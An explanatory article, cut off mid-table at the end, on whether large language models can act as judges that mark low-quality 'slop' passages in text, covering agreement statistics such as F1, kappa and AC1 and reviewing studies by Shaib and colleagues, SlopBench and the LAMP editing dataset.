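# Can large language models detect low-quality passages in text?

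## What the model is asked to do and how its answer is scored

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can both write and assess text. A *model judge* is a large language model instructed to assess a text and return a score, a label or a list of marked passages. A score can show a writer that something is wrong, but marked passages also show where. If the model also names the fault and gives a reason, the writer can check whether the complaint is fair.

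The faults may include a weather report that contradicts the measurements behind it, a translation that drops a clause, or a news article that repeats itself. Anyone with the measurements can check the weather report, but testing model judges is difficult largely because there is no similar record to show whether a paragraph is dull.

Companies that gather text to train language models want to find low-quality passages so they can remove them. Developers want to know whether a new model writes better than the last one, and they can use a model's verdicts on text as the reward in training. Editors would like a first pass over a long draft. Cost is another reason to use a model. *LLMs as Span Annotators* (Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) estimated that marking the errors in 1,000 short machine-written reports cost about $500 with crowdworkers (people who do small paid tasks online) and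 $3.60 with OpenAI's o3-mini.

### Three tasks

The simplest task is the *whole-text label*, where the model gives one verdict on a complete text, such as "slop" or "not slop". (Slop is text that reads as generic, low-value and machine-made, whoever wrote it.) With only two possible answers, a model that guesses will still match a person's label fairly often.

Judging a passage that someone else has already marked is harder. The model doesn't have to search for faults, but it must decide whether the stated fault is really there. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a benchmark for undesirable behaviour in AI systems, includes a similar check on whole responses rather than passages. Six people and a model judge decided whether each response really showed the one rule violation attached to it. The model judge gave the same answer as the people 86.7% of the time.

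The hardest task is to find the bad passages unaided. Researchers call this *span annotation*, where a span is a continuous stretch of text, from a word or two to several sentences. In Kasner and colleagues' formal definition, a human or machine annotator receives a text, a list of fault categories, written guidelines and, where there is one, a source (such as the original of a translation or the table behind a report). The annotator returns a set of annotations ⟨s, e, c, r⟩, where s and e are the span's start and end positions, c is the category and r is an optional reason. The set can contain any number of annotations, and the correct set may be empty.

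In practice, the model should not supply s and e itself. In *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation*, Almaghout, Federmann and Gao (2026) asked four models for the positions and found that, for each model, at least 80% of the spans at those positions did not match the words the model had quoted, so they searched the text for the quoted words instead. The format also cannot record some faults, such as a missing sentence, which has no characters to mark, or a flat overall style, which is not confined to one span.

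Success at one of these tasks is weak evidence about the others, so it helps that *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text* (Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues, 2025) tested whole-text labels and span extraction separately.

### People in place of an answer key

Most kinds of writing quality have no answer key, so researchers ask people to mark the same texts, treat their marks as the *reference annotation*, and measure how closely the model's marks match it. But people disagree, sometimes widely, and then the model's score depends on whom the researchers hired.

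*Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) compares one model judge's scores for 1,600 summaries with ratings of the same summaries by three experts and five crowdworkers. The judge's scores correlated at 0.43 to 0.61 with the experts' ratings but at only 0.03 to 0.07 with the crowdworkers', where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. The crowdworkers' combined ratings were reliable by the usual statistical test, so carelessness probably doesn't explain the gap. The experts' ratings predicted the crowdworkers' no better than the model's scores did. The two panels seem to have been rating different things, so a claim that a judge agrees with humans has no definite meaning unless it specifies which humans.

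### Precision, recall and F1

Suppose a human marks 100 characters of an article as bad, the model marks 60, and 30 characters fall under both. *Precision* is the share of the model's marks that the human also made: 30/60, or 0.50. *Recall* is the share of the human's marks that the model also made: 30/100, or 0.30. F1 is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.50 × 0.30 / 0.80 = 0.375

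The harmonic mean is closer to the lower of precision and recall, so high recall alone does not produce a good F1. If the article has 1,000 characters and the model marks every one of them, recall is 1, precision is 0.10 and F1 is only 0.18. Swapping which annotator counts as the reference swaps precision and recall but leaves F1 the same, so F1 can also be used to compare two human annotators.

The score described so far is the lenient version, which ignores fault categories. The strict version counts an overlap only where the categories also match. If the human and the model assigned the same category to 20 of the 30 shared characters, strict precision is 0.33, recall 0.20 and F1 0.25. Kasner and colleagues call the two versions "soft" and "hard" and report the difference between them. A large difference suggests that the model finds the right places but assigns the wrong categories.

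The same marks can get very different F1 scores depending on how overlap is counted. Suppose the human's 100 characters consist of a 90-character sentence and a separate 10-character phrase. The model marks the phrase exactly, and also a 50-character stretch that shares 20 characters with the sentence. Pooling all the characters gives the 0.375 above. Kasner and colleagues instead calculate the overlap for each span and average the results, so a short phrase counts as much as a long sentence. Their formula gives a precision of (1 + 0.40)/2 = 0.70, a recall of (1 + 0.22)/2 = 0.61, and an F1 of 0.65. One of the measures that Almaghout and colleagues report treats two spans as a match if they share even one character, which gives the model a score of 1. Researchers still disagree about which rule is fairest, and F1 scores from two studies are comparable only if both studies used the same one.

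F1 also ignores items that neither annotator marked. *Better to be in agreement than in bad company*, a critical review of agreement measures, writes it as 2a/(2a + b + c), where a is the number of items both annotators marked, and b and c are the numbers marked by only one or the other. Ignoring unmarked items is mostly useful for spans, because nearly all of a typical text is unmarked and would otherwise dominate the score. But when neither the human nor the model finds a fault, F1 is undefined, even though the model answered correctly. Kasner and colleagues therefore add a separate score for texts that at least one annotator left unmarked, equal to 1/(1 + the number of marks the other one made). It is 1 when neither marks anything and 0.25 when one of them makes three marks.

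### Agreement beyond chance

Whole-text labels come in fixed units: a hundred texts, a hundred answers. Here researchers usually start from *raw agreement*, the share of texts on which two annotators give the same answer, and then correct it for the agreement that guessing would produce. (The commonest correction, Cohen's kappa, does not fit free spans, as Kasner and colleagues point out, because each annotator decides how many units there are and where they lie.)

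If two annotators each flag 10 of 100 texts as bad, and 4 of those texts are the same, then both pass 84 texts. They agree on 88 texts in total, so their raw agreement is 0.88. This is high even though they disagree on 12 of the 16 texts that at least one of them flagged.

Cohen's kappa is

kappa = (Ao − Ae) / (1 − Ae)

where Ao is the observed agreement and Ae the agreement expected by chance. Two people who each flagged a random tenth of the texts would both flag 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.01 of them and both pass 0.90 × 0.90 = 0.81. So Ae is 0.82, and kappa is (0.88 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) = 0.33.

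The value is low because of *prevalence*, the share of texts that have the fault. If each annotator had flagged 50 texts, with 44 in common, raw agreement would again be 0.88, but Ae would fall to 0.50 and kappa would rise to 0.76. Artstein and Poesio (2008), in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, a standard survey of these measures, think the drop at low prevalence is justified. When almost every text is fine, an annotator who passes everything without reading will be right almost every time, so annotators should be judged on whether they agree on the rare cases. They show that kappa then comes close to the share of one annotator's flags that the other annotator also made, which is 4 out of 10 in the original example.

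Gwet (2008), in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, treats the same drop in kappa as a defect. Gwet argues that annotators guess on some items and know the answer on the rest, and that kappa's chance term is badly estimated when nearly everything falls in one category. Gwet's AC1 keeps the formula but changes the chance term, Ae, to 2p(1 − p), where p is the average share of texts flagged. This is one half, the probability that a guess produces agreement, multiplied by 4p(1 − p), an estimate of how often at least one annotator guesses. With p at 0.10, Ae is 0.18 and AC1 is (0.88 − 0.18)/(1 − 0.18) = 0.85.

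So the same two annotators get 0.33 or 0.85. In Gwet's example, two raters look for a trait in 125 people, agree that 118 have it, and disagree on the other 7. Raw agreement is 0.944, but Scott's pi, a close relative of kappa, is slightly below zero. Gwet considers this clearly wrong for such a reliable pair. The low score can also be defended, because the raters made seven "absent" calls between them and agreed on none of them.

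Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017), in *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, side with Gwet and suggest that it might always be appropriate to use AC1. They compared AC1 with kappa on three evaluators' classifications of 57 clinical trials. On a feature where nearly all the trials fell in one class, kappa was 0.042 and AC1 was 0.881. On a more evenly divided feature, kappa was 0.735 and AC1 was 0.750.

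For the job of finding bad text that advice looks doubtful. Consider a model that flags nothing, compared with a person who flags 10 texts in 100:

| Case (100 texts) | Raw agreement | Cohen's kappa | Gwet's AC1 | F1 on flagged texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each annotator flags 10, 4 in common | 0.88 | 0.33 | 0.85 | 0.40 |
| Each annotator flags 50, 44 in common | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.88 |
| One annotator flags 10, the other none | 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.89 | 0.00 |

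The useless model gets a higher AC1 than two people who read the texts. But kappa depends on very few cases here. If the two readers had shared 5 flags instead of 4, kappa would have been 0.44 instead of 0.33. It is sensible to report prevalence and raw agreement alongside the chosen coefficient.

Correcting for chance lowers agreement scores in real studies too. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review, cites a dataset on which raw agreement was 0.80 and kappa was 0.59. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three annotators rated legal reasoning and put nearly every rating at the top of the scale. Their chance-corrected agreement was between 0.09 and 0.14, even though they all ranked the three tested systems in the same order.

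These numbers are often reported with labels such as "moderate" or "substantial". The labels come from a scale that Landis and Koch made for kappa in 1977, and *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns against using them for AC1. When the scale is used for both, agreement on one set of psychiatric diagnoses in *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1 when calculating inter-rater reliability* is "moderate" by kappa (0.565) but "substantial" by AC1 (0.757).

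Krippendorff's alpha, which recurs in work on translation, starts from disagreement:

alpha = 1 − Do / De

Do is the observed disagreement and De is the disagreement expected by chance, which alpha estimates from all the annotators' labels pooled together. For the 100 texts with 4 shared flags, Do is 0.12, De is about 0.18 and alpha is 0.34, close to kappa. Krippendorff (2011) explains in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* that alpha works for any number of annotators, tolerates missing answers, and handles numerical scores as well as labels. With scores, it can weight each disagreement by the square of its size, so that a gap of three points counts nine times as much as a gap of one. The choice of weighting changes the result. For one set of ratings by four observers, Krippendorff gets an alpha of 0.743 when he treats the numbers as category names and 0.849 when he treats them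 as quantities.

By convention, an alpha of at least 0.667 is needed to support even tentative conclusions, and 0.80 is a stricter cutoff. Whether labels pass can depend on which agreement coefficient is used. Artstein and Poesio constructed a set of 100 labelled utterances that passes the 0.80 cutoff by kappa (0.801) but fails it by Scott's pi (0.7995). Almaghout and colleagues use the 0.667 cutoff but caution that it may be unrealistic for a task as hard and subjective as marking errors in translations.

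### What human–human agreement is worth

The usual standard for judging a model is *human–human agreement*, or how well two people match on the same texts. In *EUDAIMONIA*, the model judge reached a kappa of 0.71 with the human annotators, who reached 0.76 with one another. On that task, the model agreed with the annotators about as well as they agreed with each other.

Agreement between human annotators can be too low to be a useful benchmark. If two people barely agree, a model that matches their level of agreement has achieved very little. Almaghout and colleagues warn against treating a model as a substitute for people merely because it agrees with them better than they agree with one another. Human agreement can also be misleadingly high. Artstein and Poesio cite Krippendorff's requirements that a fair test use at least three annotators, chosen by stated criteria, who work independently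 from instructions fixed in advance. Old collaborators may agree because they know what the study is for. Annotators who settle their differences by discussion may well produce better marks, but their agreement afterwards no longer measures how closely two people with the same instructions would agree on their own.

High agreement between raters does not show that their ratings are correct, because raters can share a prejudice, whether they are people or models. The model judges in *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* were consistent, but they followed a pattern common to the models and did not match the human ratings.

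### When model and human disagree

Low agreement between a model and a human can mean that the model is wrong, that the human is wrong, or that the guidelines allow both answers. The agreement coefficient alone doesn't show which, so someone has to reread the disputed passages, or at least check how well the humans agreed with one another.

When human raters agree closely with each other but a model's scores differ from theirs, the model is probably the source of the difference. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), nine annotators' ratings correlated at 0.967 on average, so human variability can explain little of a model judge's divergence. Almaghout and colleagues found an even clearer case in translations from English into Egyptian Arabic. About 60% of the translations were in Modern Standard Arabic, the wrong variety, and under the instructions these should have scored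 zero. The human raters gave them zero, but the four models gave them high scores because they were otherwise accurate.

In the same study, two rounds of human annotation for Hindi and Thai had agreement scores of around zero or below. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed far better with one round than with the other, which suggests that something went wrong in one of the human rounds. Kasner and colleagues rechecked 108 marks by crowdworkers who had passed a qualifying test, and judged only 45% of the marks correct.

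They had looked because the model marks they judged correct, in machine-written reports and propagandistic news articles, overlapped the human annotators' marks by only 24%, or 51% if one ignores the category. Human error explains some of that gap but probably not all of it, because a text can contain more faults than any one reader will bother to mark, and guidelines seldom specify how many to mark. When Shaib and colleagues had five copy-editors mark the same texts in a pilot, most of the disagreements came from labelling strategy (whether to mark every fault or only the most salient) and terminology (whether "fluency" meant natural language or correct grammar).

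## Marking slop in news articles and search answers

Slop has no agreed definition, so Shaib and colleagues first asked 19 people what the word means. They turned the responses into a list of faults, paid professional copy-editors to mark those faults in news articles and answers to search queries, and gave several language models the same task. The paper came out in September 2025. A revision in October 2026 changed some agreement figures and added tests, but a few results still differ between its text and its tables.

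### From 19 definitions to seven codes

Six of the 19 people worked in natural language processing (the branch of computing that deals with text), five in writing, three in machine learning, two in engineering, two in linguistics and one in philosophy. Nearly all had at least three years' experience in their field. Only 11 had heard "slop" used for AI output before. Each person wrote a definition of the term and listed the features of a text that go with it.

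Shaib and colleagues picked out the key terms in these answers and added codes, their name for categories of fault, until further answers produced no new ones. They merged overlapping codes in the initial list of 15 (vagueness went into information density, for example) and, after discussion with the copy-editors, settled on 11 narrow codes. They grouped these into seven broader codes under three themes: information utility (whether the text tells the reader anything useful), information quality (whether it is accurate and suitably balanced) and style quality (how it reads).

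| Theme | Code | What counts as a fault | Experts who raised it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information utility | Density | Many words, little information | 5 |
| Information utility | Relevance | Material that doesn't serve the question or topic | 9 |
| Information quality | Factuality | False, invented or misleading statements | 7 |
| Information quality | Bias | One-sided claims, or no point of view where the text needs one | 2 |
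| Style quality | Structure | Repetition (7); formulaic patterns (2) | 7 and 2 |
| Style quality | Coherence | Ideas that don't connect or are hard to follow | 6 |
| Style quality | Tone | Unnatural phrasing (4); wordiness (5); needless jargon (1); unsuitable voice (3) | 4, 5, 1 and 3 |

The experts' support for these codes is uneven. Nearly half mentioned relevance, but only two mentioned bias and one mentioned needless jargon. The bias code also combines two nearly opposite faults, so two readers could both apply it correctly while looking for different things. An editor could use it for a claim that an economic policy benefited everyone, or for a film review that gives the budget and the star rating but no opinion.

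The editors' guide defined every narrow code and gave an example of each. The example of unnatural phrasing was "The earthen area that formerly held the puddle was now dry", where most people would write that the puddle had dried up. The faults in real articles are usually less obvious. One article mentions a "secret" code printed just beneath the sell-by date, then later tells readers to find the secret code, which is usually near the sell-by date. All three editors in the main study marked this passage for structure because it repeats information.

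In an article on heatwaves, all the editors also marked a sentence that compares climate change to adding steroids to the weather. The article attributes the remark to a real Princeton climate scientist, but the quotation is apparently not his. A careful reader can spot the repeated sell-by date, but the false quotation looks normal, and an editor has to look it up to know that it is wrong. A model given only the article and the guide can't do that, so it must rely on what it learned in training.

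*Why Slop Matters* (2026) argues that slop has no sharp boundary and that its examples share only a family resemblance. Two of the typical features it proposes are that the text took little effort to produce and that it is meant for mass distribution online. Neither a copy-editor nor a model can tell these from the text alone. If the argument is right, a better list of codes would help people explain their judgments but would not establish which whole-text labels are correct.

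### The texts and the copy-editors

The 150 news articles came from a collection that Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer built to study how well people recognise AI writing. It pairs articles from eight American publications, including the Associated Press and the *New York Times*, with versions that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o or o1-pro wrote from the headline. The models had instructions to avoid the usual signs of AI writing in some versions. The articles averaged 871 words.

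The 100 question-answering items were much shorter, at about 55 words. Shaib and colleagues took real Bing queries from MS MARCO, a public dataset, gave each query and a set of web passages to models such as Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-27B, and used the models' answers as the items.

Three of the five copy-editors in the pilot stayed for the main study. They were native English speakers from North America with 15 to 30 years of professional experience. Each editor first read the whole text and decided whether it was slop, then highlighted the faulty passages, assigned one or more codes to each, and rated how annoying it was. Under the written instructions, editors were to mark only the most significant problems and not to assume that a text was slop because it seemed AI-written. They could also mark passages in a text that was acceptable overall.

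Each editor reviewed 71 articles and 41 answers. Only 45 articles and 10 answers went to all three editors, so most of the texts have only one editor's marks.

### How far the editors agreed

The editors appeared to agree well about which passages were bad. For each pair of editors, Shaib and colleagues calculated how much their markings overlapped, ignoring the codes. In the 2025 text, they counted overlapping words within each paragraph, and the three pairs scored 0.80, 0.65 and 0.68. In the revision, they counted characters instead and got nearly the same results.

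These numbers are inflated, however, because a paragraph that neither editor marked counts as a precision of 1. Suppose two editors both leave 60 paragraphs out of 100 blank, and their precision averages 0.50 on the other 40. Their overall average is (60 × 1 + 40 × 0.50)/100 = 0.80, the same as the best pair's score. Agreeing that a paragraph is fine deserves some credit, but a high average can hide disagreement about which words are bad when both editors object to a paragraph.

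On the whole-text label the editors hardly agreed at all:

| Pair of editors | Span precision (revision) | Kappa, news | AC1, news | Kappa, all texts (revision) | AC1, all texts (revision) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.80 | −0.15 | 0.12 | −0.12 | 0.07 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.64 | 0.29 | 0.42 | 0.11 | 0.21 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.67 | 0.06 | 0.28 | 0.01 | 0.16 |

The first two editors agreed slightly less often than they would have by chance. Including the search answers lowered one pair's kappa from 0.29 to 0.11. All three editors saw only ten of those answers, so a few texts can evidently change these figures a lot.

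Shaib and colleagues attribute the low kappas to the low prevalence of slop and prefer AC1, which is more lenient with rare categories. That explanation is not very convincing here, because slop was not rare. On average, the editors called 34% of the articles slop. Two editors who each flagged a random 34% would agree on about 55% of the articles. If every editor flagged about that share, the kappas imply that the real pairs agreed on between 48% and 68%, which is not far from guessing, whichever coefficient one prefers.

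Editors 1 and 2 had the most similar marks of any pair but agreed least on the label. Two editors can apparently notice the same flaws and still disagree about whether those flaws make the article slop. Shaib and colleagues tested this by fitting a regression for each editor on the news articles to see which codes predicted that editor's verdict. Density, relevance, factuality and bias all predicted editor 1's verdict. Only density was a significant predictor for editor 2, and no code was for editor 3.

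Relevance, density, tone, coherence and bias predicted the slop label in news articles, whereas factuality and structure were the strongest predictors in search answers. This makes sense, since someone who wants a quick answer will forgive dull prose more readily than a wrong fact.

Across all texts, the number of marked passages correlated with the slop label at 0.63. Shaib and colleagues take this kind of result as support for their taxonomy, but their instructions may have produced part of it. Editors had to decide whether a text was slop and, "if yes", highlight passages. An editor who took this literally would mark passages only in texts they had already judged to be slop, which would by itself produce a correlation.

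Agreement on individual codes also varied, from an AC1 of 0.76 for factuality, though its kappa was only 0.23, to an AC1 of 0.20 and a kappa below zero for tone. Editors 1 and 2 had a respectable kappa of 0.61 on factuality, but editor 3 reached only 0.04 with each of them. Editor 3 also used the density code much more than the others. Its prevalence was 9% for editors 1 and 2 together and over half for either pair that included editor 3. The editors attributed such differences to editing style. The differences remained after three rounds of guided discussion, so further training would probably not have removed them.

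### The models' verdicts on whole texts

Shaib and colleagues gave three models the slop guide and asked for a yes-or-no verdict on each text. Two of them, OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3-mini, are *reasoning models*, which learned in training to write out intermediate steps before answering. The third, DeepSeek-V3, is not a reasoning model.

| Annotator | Kappa with humans | Precision | Recall | Share of texts called slop |
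|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.01 | 0.38 | 0.12 | 8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | −0.01 | 0.25 | 0.08 | 3% |
| o3-mini | 0.03 | 0.42 | 0.08 | 7% |
| Copy-editors | – | – | – | 34% |

GPT-5's precision of 0.38 is only slightly better than guessing. If 34% of the texts are slop, a model that flags texts at random has an expected precision of 0.34. GPT-5 flags 8% of texts, which would be 20 out of 250. About eight of those flags would be correct, compared with about seven if the 20 texts were chosen at random. By the same calculation, o3-mini beats chance by only one or two texts, and DeepSeek-V3 does slightly worse than chance.

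The DeepSeek-V3 figures are inconsistent. A model that flags 3% of the texts and is right a quarter of the time would find about 2% of the slop when 34% of the texts are slop, but the published recall is 8%. Some of the numbers may be averages over editors, or one may be a mistake, but in either case the model found very little of the slop.

All three models failed to reproduce the editors' labels, but the editors also failed to reproduce one another's. In the revision, kappa between pairs of editors ranges from −0.12 to 0.11, and the models' values of −0.01 to 0.03 fall within that range. Even a perfect imitation of editor 1 would have scored badly against editor 2, so the models' near-zero kappa cannot show that they are worse judges than the editors.

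On average, the editors labeled a third of the texts as slop, while every model labeled less than a tenth. The editors disagreed about which texts were slop, but that doesn't easily explain this gap. A developer who used one of these models to filter articles would have kept nearly all of them.

One possible reason is that the models had a stricter threshold for calling a text slop. Yes-or-no answers can't distinguish this from an inability to recognise slop. If GPT-5 had instead ranked the texts from worst to best, one could have told the two apart by checking whether the editors disliked the worst-ranked third more than the rest.

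The prompt may also have contributed. Its definition of slop begins with low-quality text generated by AI. The editors' guide begins the same way but adds that human writing can be sloppy too, a sentence the published prompt omits. A model that took the definition literally would have said yes only if it suspected AI authorship, and models of that period were not especially good at detecting it. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) tested whether models could tell if a person or an AI had written a document's prose. GPT-4o, from 2024, was right 55% of the time, and GPT-5.2, from 2025, was right 75% of the time.

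In the revision, Shaib and colleagues tried asking GPT-5 about one code at a time, with only the matching part of the guide. Precision rose to 0.81, but prevalence in this test was 82%, so random flagging would have done just as well. The most common phrases in GPT-5's reasons included "the article stays focused" (56 times), "no clear factual inaccuracies" (49) and "and easy to follow" (44). This praise suggests that GPT-5 often checked an article for gross errors and passed it when it found none, even though an article can be focused, accurate and easy to follow and still have little to say.

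### The passages GPT-5 marked

The whole-text label may be too vague a target. Marking passages should be a fairer test, since the editors agreed more on passages than on whole-text labels. Shaib and colleagues report extraction scores for only one of the models that worked from a prompt alone, GPT-5. They asked it for a minimal set of short verbatim quotations, first with no worked examples and then with one, three or five.

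The paper gives two sets of results, and the revision did not reconcile them:

| Worked examples in the prompt | Precision / recall in the text | F1 from those figures | Precision / recall in the table | F1 from those figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.08 / 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.14 / 0.11 | 0.12 |
| 1 | – | – | 0.14 / 0.11 | 0.12 |
| 3 | – | – | 0.16 / 0.13 | 0.14 |
| 5 | 0.13 / 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.13 / 0.10 | 0.11 |

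In the paper's text, GPT-5 has higher recall than precision and improves somewhat with five examples, but in the table its precision is higher and the examples make no improvement. This discrepancy matters to anyone deciding whether to put examples in a prompt, but it matters less for the main result. On either set of figures, GPT-5 missed at least 80% of what the editors marked, and at least 84% of what it marked was text the editors had not marked.

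Shaib and colleagues compared the passages GPT-5 marked with and without examples and found an F1 of 0.65 to 0.67 between the two runs. That is far higher than GPT-5's agreement with the editors, so its marks were not random. It seems to have applied fairly stable criteria, and the examples did little to replace them with the editors' criteria.

GPT-5's precision of 0.14 and the editors' 0.80 measure different things, so they don't show that the model was almost six times worse. In the 2025 text, the editors' overlap is in words and GPT-5's is in characters, though the revision suggests that this matters little. The treatment of blank paragraphs matters more. The editors' score is an average over paragraphs that counts a paragraph as 1 when both editors left it unmarked. For the models, the published procedure joins all the texts into one string of characters and calculates precision once,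 so a paragraph that nobody marked has no effect. In the earlier example with 60 blank paragraphs, the first method gives 0.80, while the second would give close to 0.50.

It is also unclear how far GPT-5's precision of 0.14 is above chance. Random marking has a precision equal to the share of characters the editors marked. GPT-5's precision would be 1.4 times chance if they marked a tenth of the text, and seven times chance if they marked a fiftieth, but too low to be useful even then. The cleanest comparison would score each editor against the others, and GPT-5 against each editor, by the same pooled method on the same 45 articles.

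The task also differed slightly. The editors read whole articles, but GPT-5 was told in its prompt that it would receive a paragraph. If it did receive the articles one paragraph at a time, it could not have noticed when a point repeated one from three paragraphs earlier. The prompt also had no separate code for wordiness, although the definition of density partly covers it. And although GPT-5 was asked for short quotations, its spans averaged 58 characters, against 41 for the editors. Longer spans tend to lower precision because they include words around the fault.

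Some of the passages that only GPT-5 marked may have had minor faults, because the editors had instructions to mark only the most significant problems.

Shaib and colleagues counted the three-word phrases in o3-mini's reasons for its marks and found that the reasons focused on information density much more than the editors' did. Density is an easy complaint to make, since almost any sentence in a news article could be shorter. But editor 3 also used the density code heavily, so o3-mini's marks might look less unusual when compared with that editor's alone than with all three editors'.

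### Text statistics and a writing-quality score

If a large model can't find slop from written instructions, a simpler program might find it using text statistics. Shaib and colleagues matched as many codes as they could to existing statistics. They measured density by how predictable each word was to a small language model, repetition by how much a text shrank when compressed, and bias by the share of words that a dictionary lists as subjective. They used readability formulas to estimate word complexity. Relevance, coherence and tone had no reliable statistic, a serious gap because all three helped predict the editors' verdicts on news.

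They then trained a linear model to predict the slop label from a weighted sum of the statistics. To evaluate it, they used the area under the precision–recall curve, which ranks the texts from most to least suspicious and averages the precision at different points down the list. A random order scores about the same as the prevalence, the share of texts labeled slop. The linear model scored 0.52 on news, where prevalence was 0.25, and 0.55 on search answers, where it was 0.27.

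That is about double what chance would give, while GPT-5's precision on whole texts was hardly above chance. The comparison is not quite fair, because the linear model was trained on the editors' own labels and GPT-5 had only the guide. Still, crude statistics captured some of what the editors disliked that GPT-5 missed. In the revision, statistics about sentence structure gave a real but weak signal. They scored 0.64 to 0.68 on a different measure, the chance that a slop text ranks above a text that isn't slop, where random guessing would score 0.5.

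Shaib and colleagues also tried a model built specifically to score prose, the Writing Quality Reward Model, which its developers had trained on professional editing of paragraphs. On news, its scores had a correlation of only 0.25 with the slop label, but 0.48 with the number of passages the editors had marked. On search answers, the two correlations were 0.15 and 0.19. (The paper gives these without a minus sign, although it reports that quality falls as the number of marks rises.)

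The editors agreed more on faults than on verdicts, so a count of faults is a steadier target than a yes or no. This may be why the link with the number of marks was stronger. The reward model scores the quality of prose, but the editors cared more about whether search answers were correct, which helps explain the weak result on those answers.

### A small model trained on the editors' marks

GPT-5 had to predict what the editors would object to from a guide and a few examples. Shaib and colleagues also trained a much smaller model on many of the editors' marks. It was a version of Alibaba's Qwen with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) that DeepSeek had trained to reason. They added passages from an existing collection of edited AI prose to the training data and converted its categories to their own, so that a cliché counted as a fault of tone. An OpenAI model wrote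 a short explanation for each mark, and the small model learned to produce explanations as well as quotations.

The paper's text and table again give different figures for the trained model. The text gives a precision of 0.33 and a recall of 0.22, for an F1 of 0.26. The table gives 0.32 and 0.30, which would make F1 about 0.31. By either set, the model did much better than GPT-5, whose best F1 with any number of examples was about 0.15.

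The model also learned to leave some passages unmarked, and it marked nothing in 44% of the held-out passages. When Shaib and colleagues excluded the passages that had no slop, precision rose from 0.33 to 0.48 and recall stayed at 0.22. If both figures come from pooled characters, nearly a third of the text the model marked was in passages that the editors had considered clean. Its other false marks were in passages that did contain slop, but on the wrong text.

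The small model may have improved by learning something general about bad prose that GPT-5 lacked, or by learning the habits of these three editors, such as how much of a paragraph they usually mark and which faults they let pass. Learning those habits would raise its score here without making it a better judge of other writing. Testing it against a fourth editor, whose marks it had never seen, would help show which explanation is right.

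Even the better result is poor for practical use. Based on the text's figures, the trained model would miss almost four-fifths of the material an editor wants to change, and two-thirds of what it highlighted would be material the editor wouldn't change.

### Newer models and related tests

The evidence that models can't find slop when prompted is therefore limited. It comes from three models released by 2025, only two of them reasoning models, and the evidence on extraction comes from just one model. Three copy-editors made the reference annotations, usually with one editor per text. The writing they marked is also dated, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o write differently from the models of late 2026.

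No one seems to have published a rerun of the study with 2026 models. The new tests in the October 2026 revision used GPT-5 again. Current models might behave differently, at least on the whole-text label. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Claude Fable 5.2 correctly identified whether a person or an AI had written the prose 94% of the time, compared with 75% for GPT-5.2. If the older models rarely answered yes because they didn't recognise AI writing, a newer one might flag many more texts. Many of those flags could still be wrong if the model treated every AI-written article as slop, which the editors' guide warned against.

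The closest follow-up, *SlopBench* (Roongta, Gaddipati and Huynh, 2026), compared how much slop different models write, without using judges. It gave 18 models 112 everyday tasks, such as declining a discount or writing a cover letter, and collected 19,928 responses. It then measured features that any reader could check by hand: how far a response ran over its word limit, how often a model reused the same opening words, how uniform its paragraphs were, and how often it used certain stock constructions.

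Counting features of a text avoids disagreement between annotators, but someone still has to choose which features to count. Shaib and colleagues' guide lists low variety of vocabulary as a sign of slop. But when Roongta and colleagues measured it, every model used a more varied vocabulary than the human writing they compared it with, in all four kinds of text. A program that flagged low variety would therefore have flagged the human writing. The human samples were old emails, blog posts, tweets and chat messages, so they may not be a fair standard for careful prose.

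They also asked visitors to a website to compare pairs of responses and pick the sloppier one. The votes were too noisy to confirm or contradict the ranking from the counts. This may be partly because tastes differ so much. Roongta and colleagues cite an analysis of 115 voters in a similar contest between models, in which the average correlation between one voter's ranking and the combined ranking was 0.04.

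Another way to get a firm answer key is to ask who wrote the text instead of how good it is. *Science or Slop?* (2026) does this for complete scientific papers, comparing AI-generated papers with human-written ones that leading venues had accepted. Its best single measure picked out the AI-generated paper in a pair up to 90.5% of the time. The results have some connection with quality, since AI-likeness fell from 26% to 12% as papers' review scores rose from 2 to 9. But a measure that distinguishes AI-generated papers from accepted ones may not distinguish good paragraphs from bad ones by the same author, which is what the copy-editors were paid to do.

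## Professional editors and the faults of AI prose

The copy-editors in the slop study only had to mark bad passages. Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2024), in *Can AI writing be salvaged?*, paid professional writers to mark bad passages and rewrite them, so each criticism came with the writer's preferred wording.

The researchers started with 1,057 published paragraphs, 815 of them from fiction in the *New Yorker* and the rest from travel writing, food writing, personal essays and advice columns. For each paragraph, GPT-4o wrote a question that the paragraph might answer. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 70B then each answered about a third of the questions, writing about 205 words per answer. The prompt told the models to avoid clichés and ornamental language.

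Eighteen writers edited the results. All had, or were studying for, a Master of Fine Arts (MFA), the usual American postgraduate degree in creative writing. They made 8,035 edits, about eight per paragraph. The collection is called LAMP, for "Language model Authored, Manually Polished".

The fault categories came from a pilot in which eight writers edited 200 paragraphs and described each problem in their own words. The researchers merged about 50 labels into seven categories and kept only those that at least four of the eight writers had raised.

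| Category | Pilot writers who raised it | Share of edits | Example from a model's paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awkward wording | 8 | 28% | The sky "seemed to hover" between dawn and dusk |
| Poor sentence structure | 4 | 20% | One sentence on a drunk man's laughter and slurred speech, which the writer split into three |
| Needless exposition | 8 | 18% | "a silent reminder of everything it once meant" |
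| Cliché | 8 | 17% | A realisation "settled over her like a heavy blanket" |
| Purple prose | 6 | – | "confusion clouded his understanding like the haze hanging over the park" |
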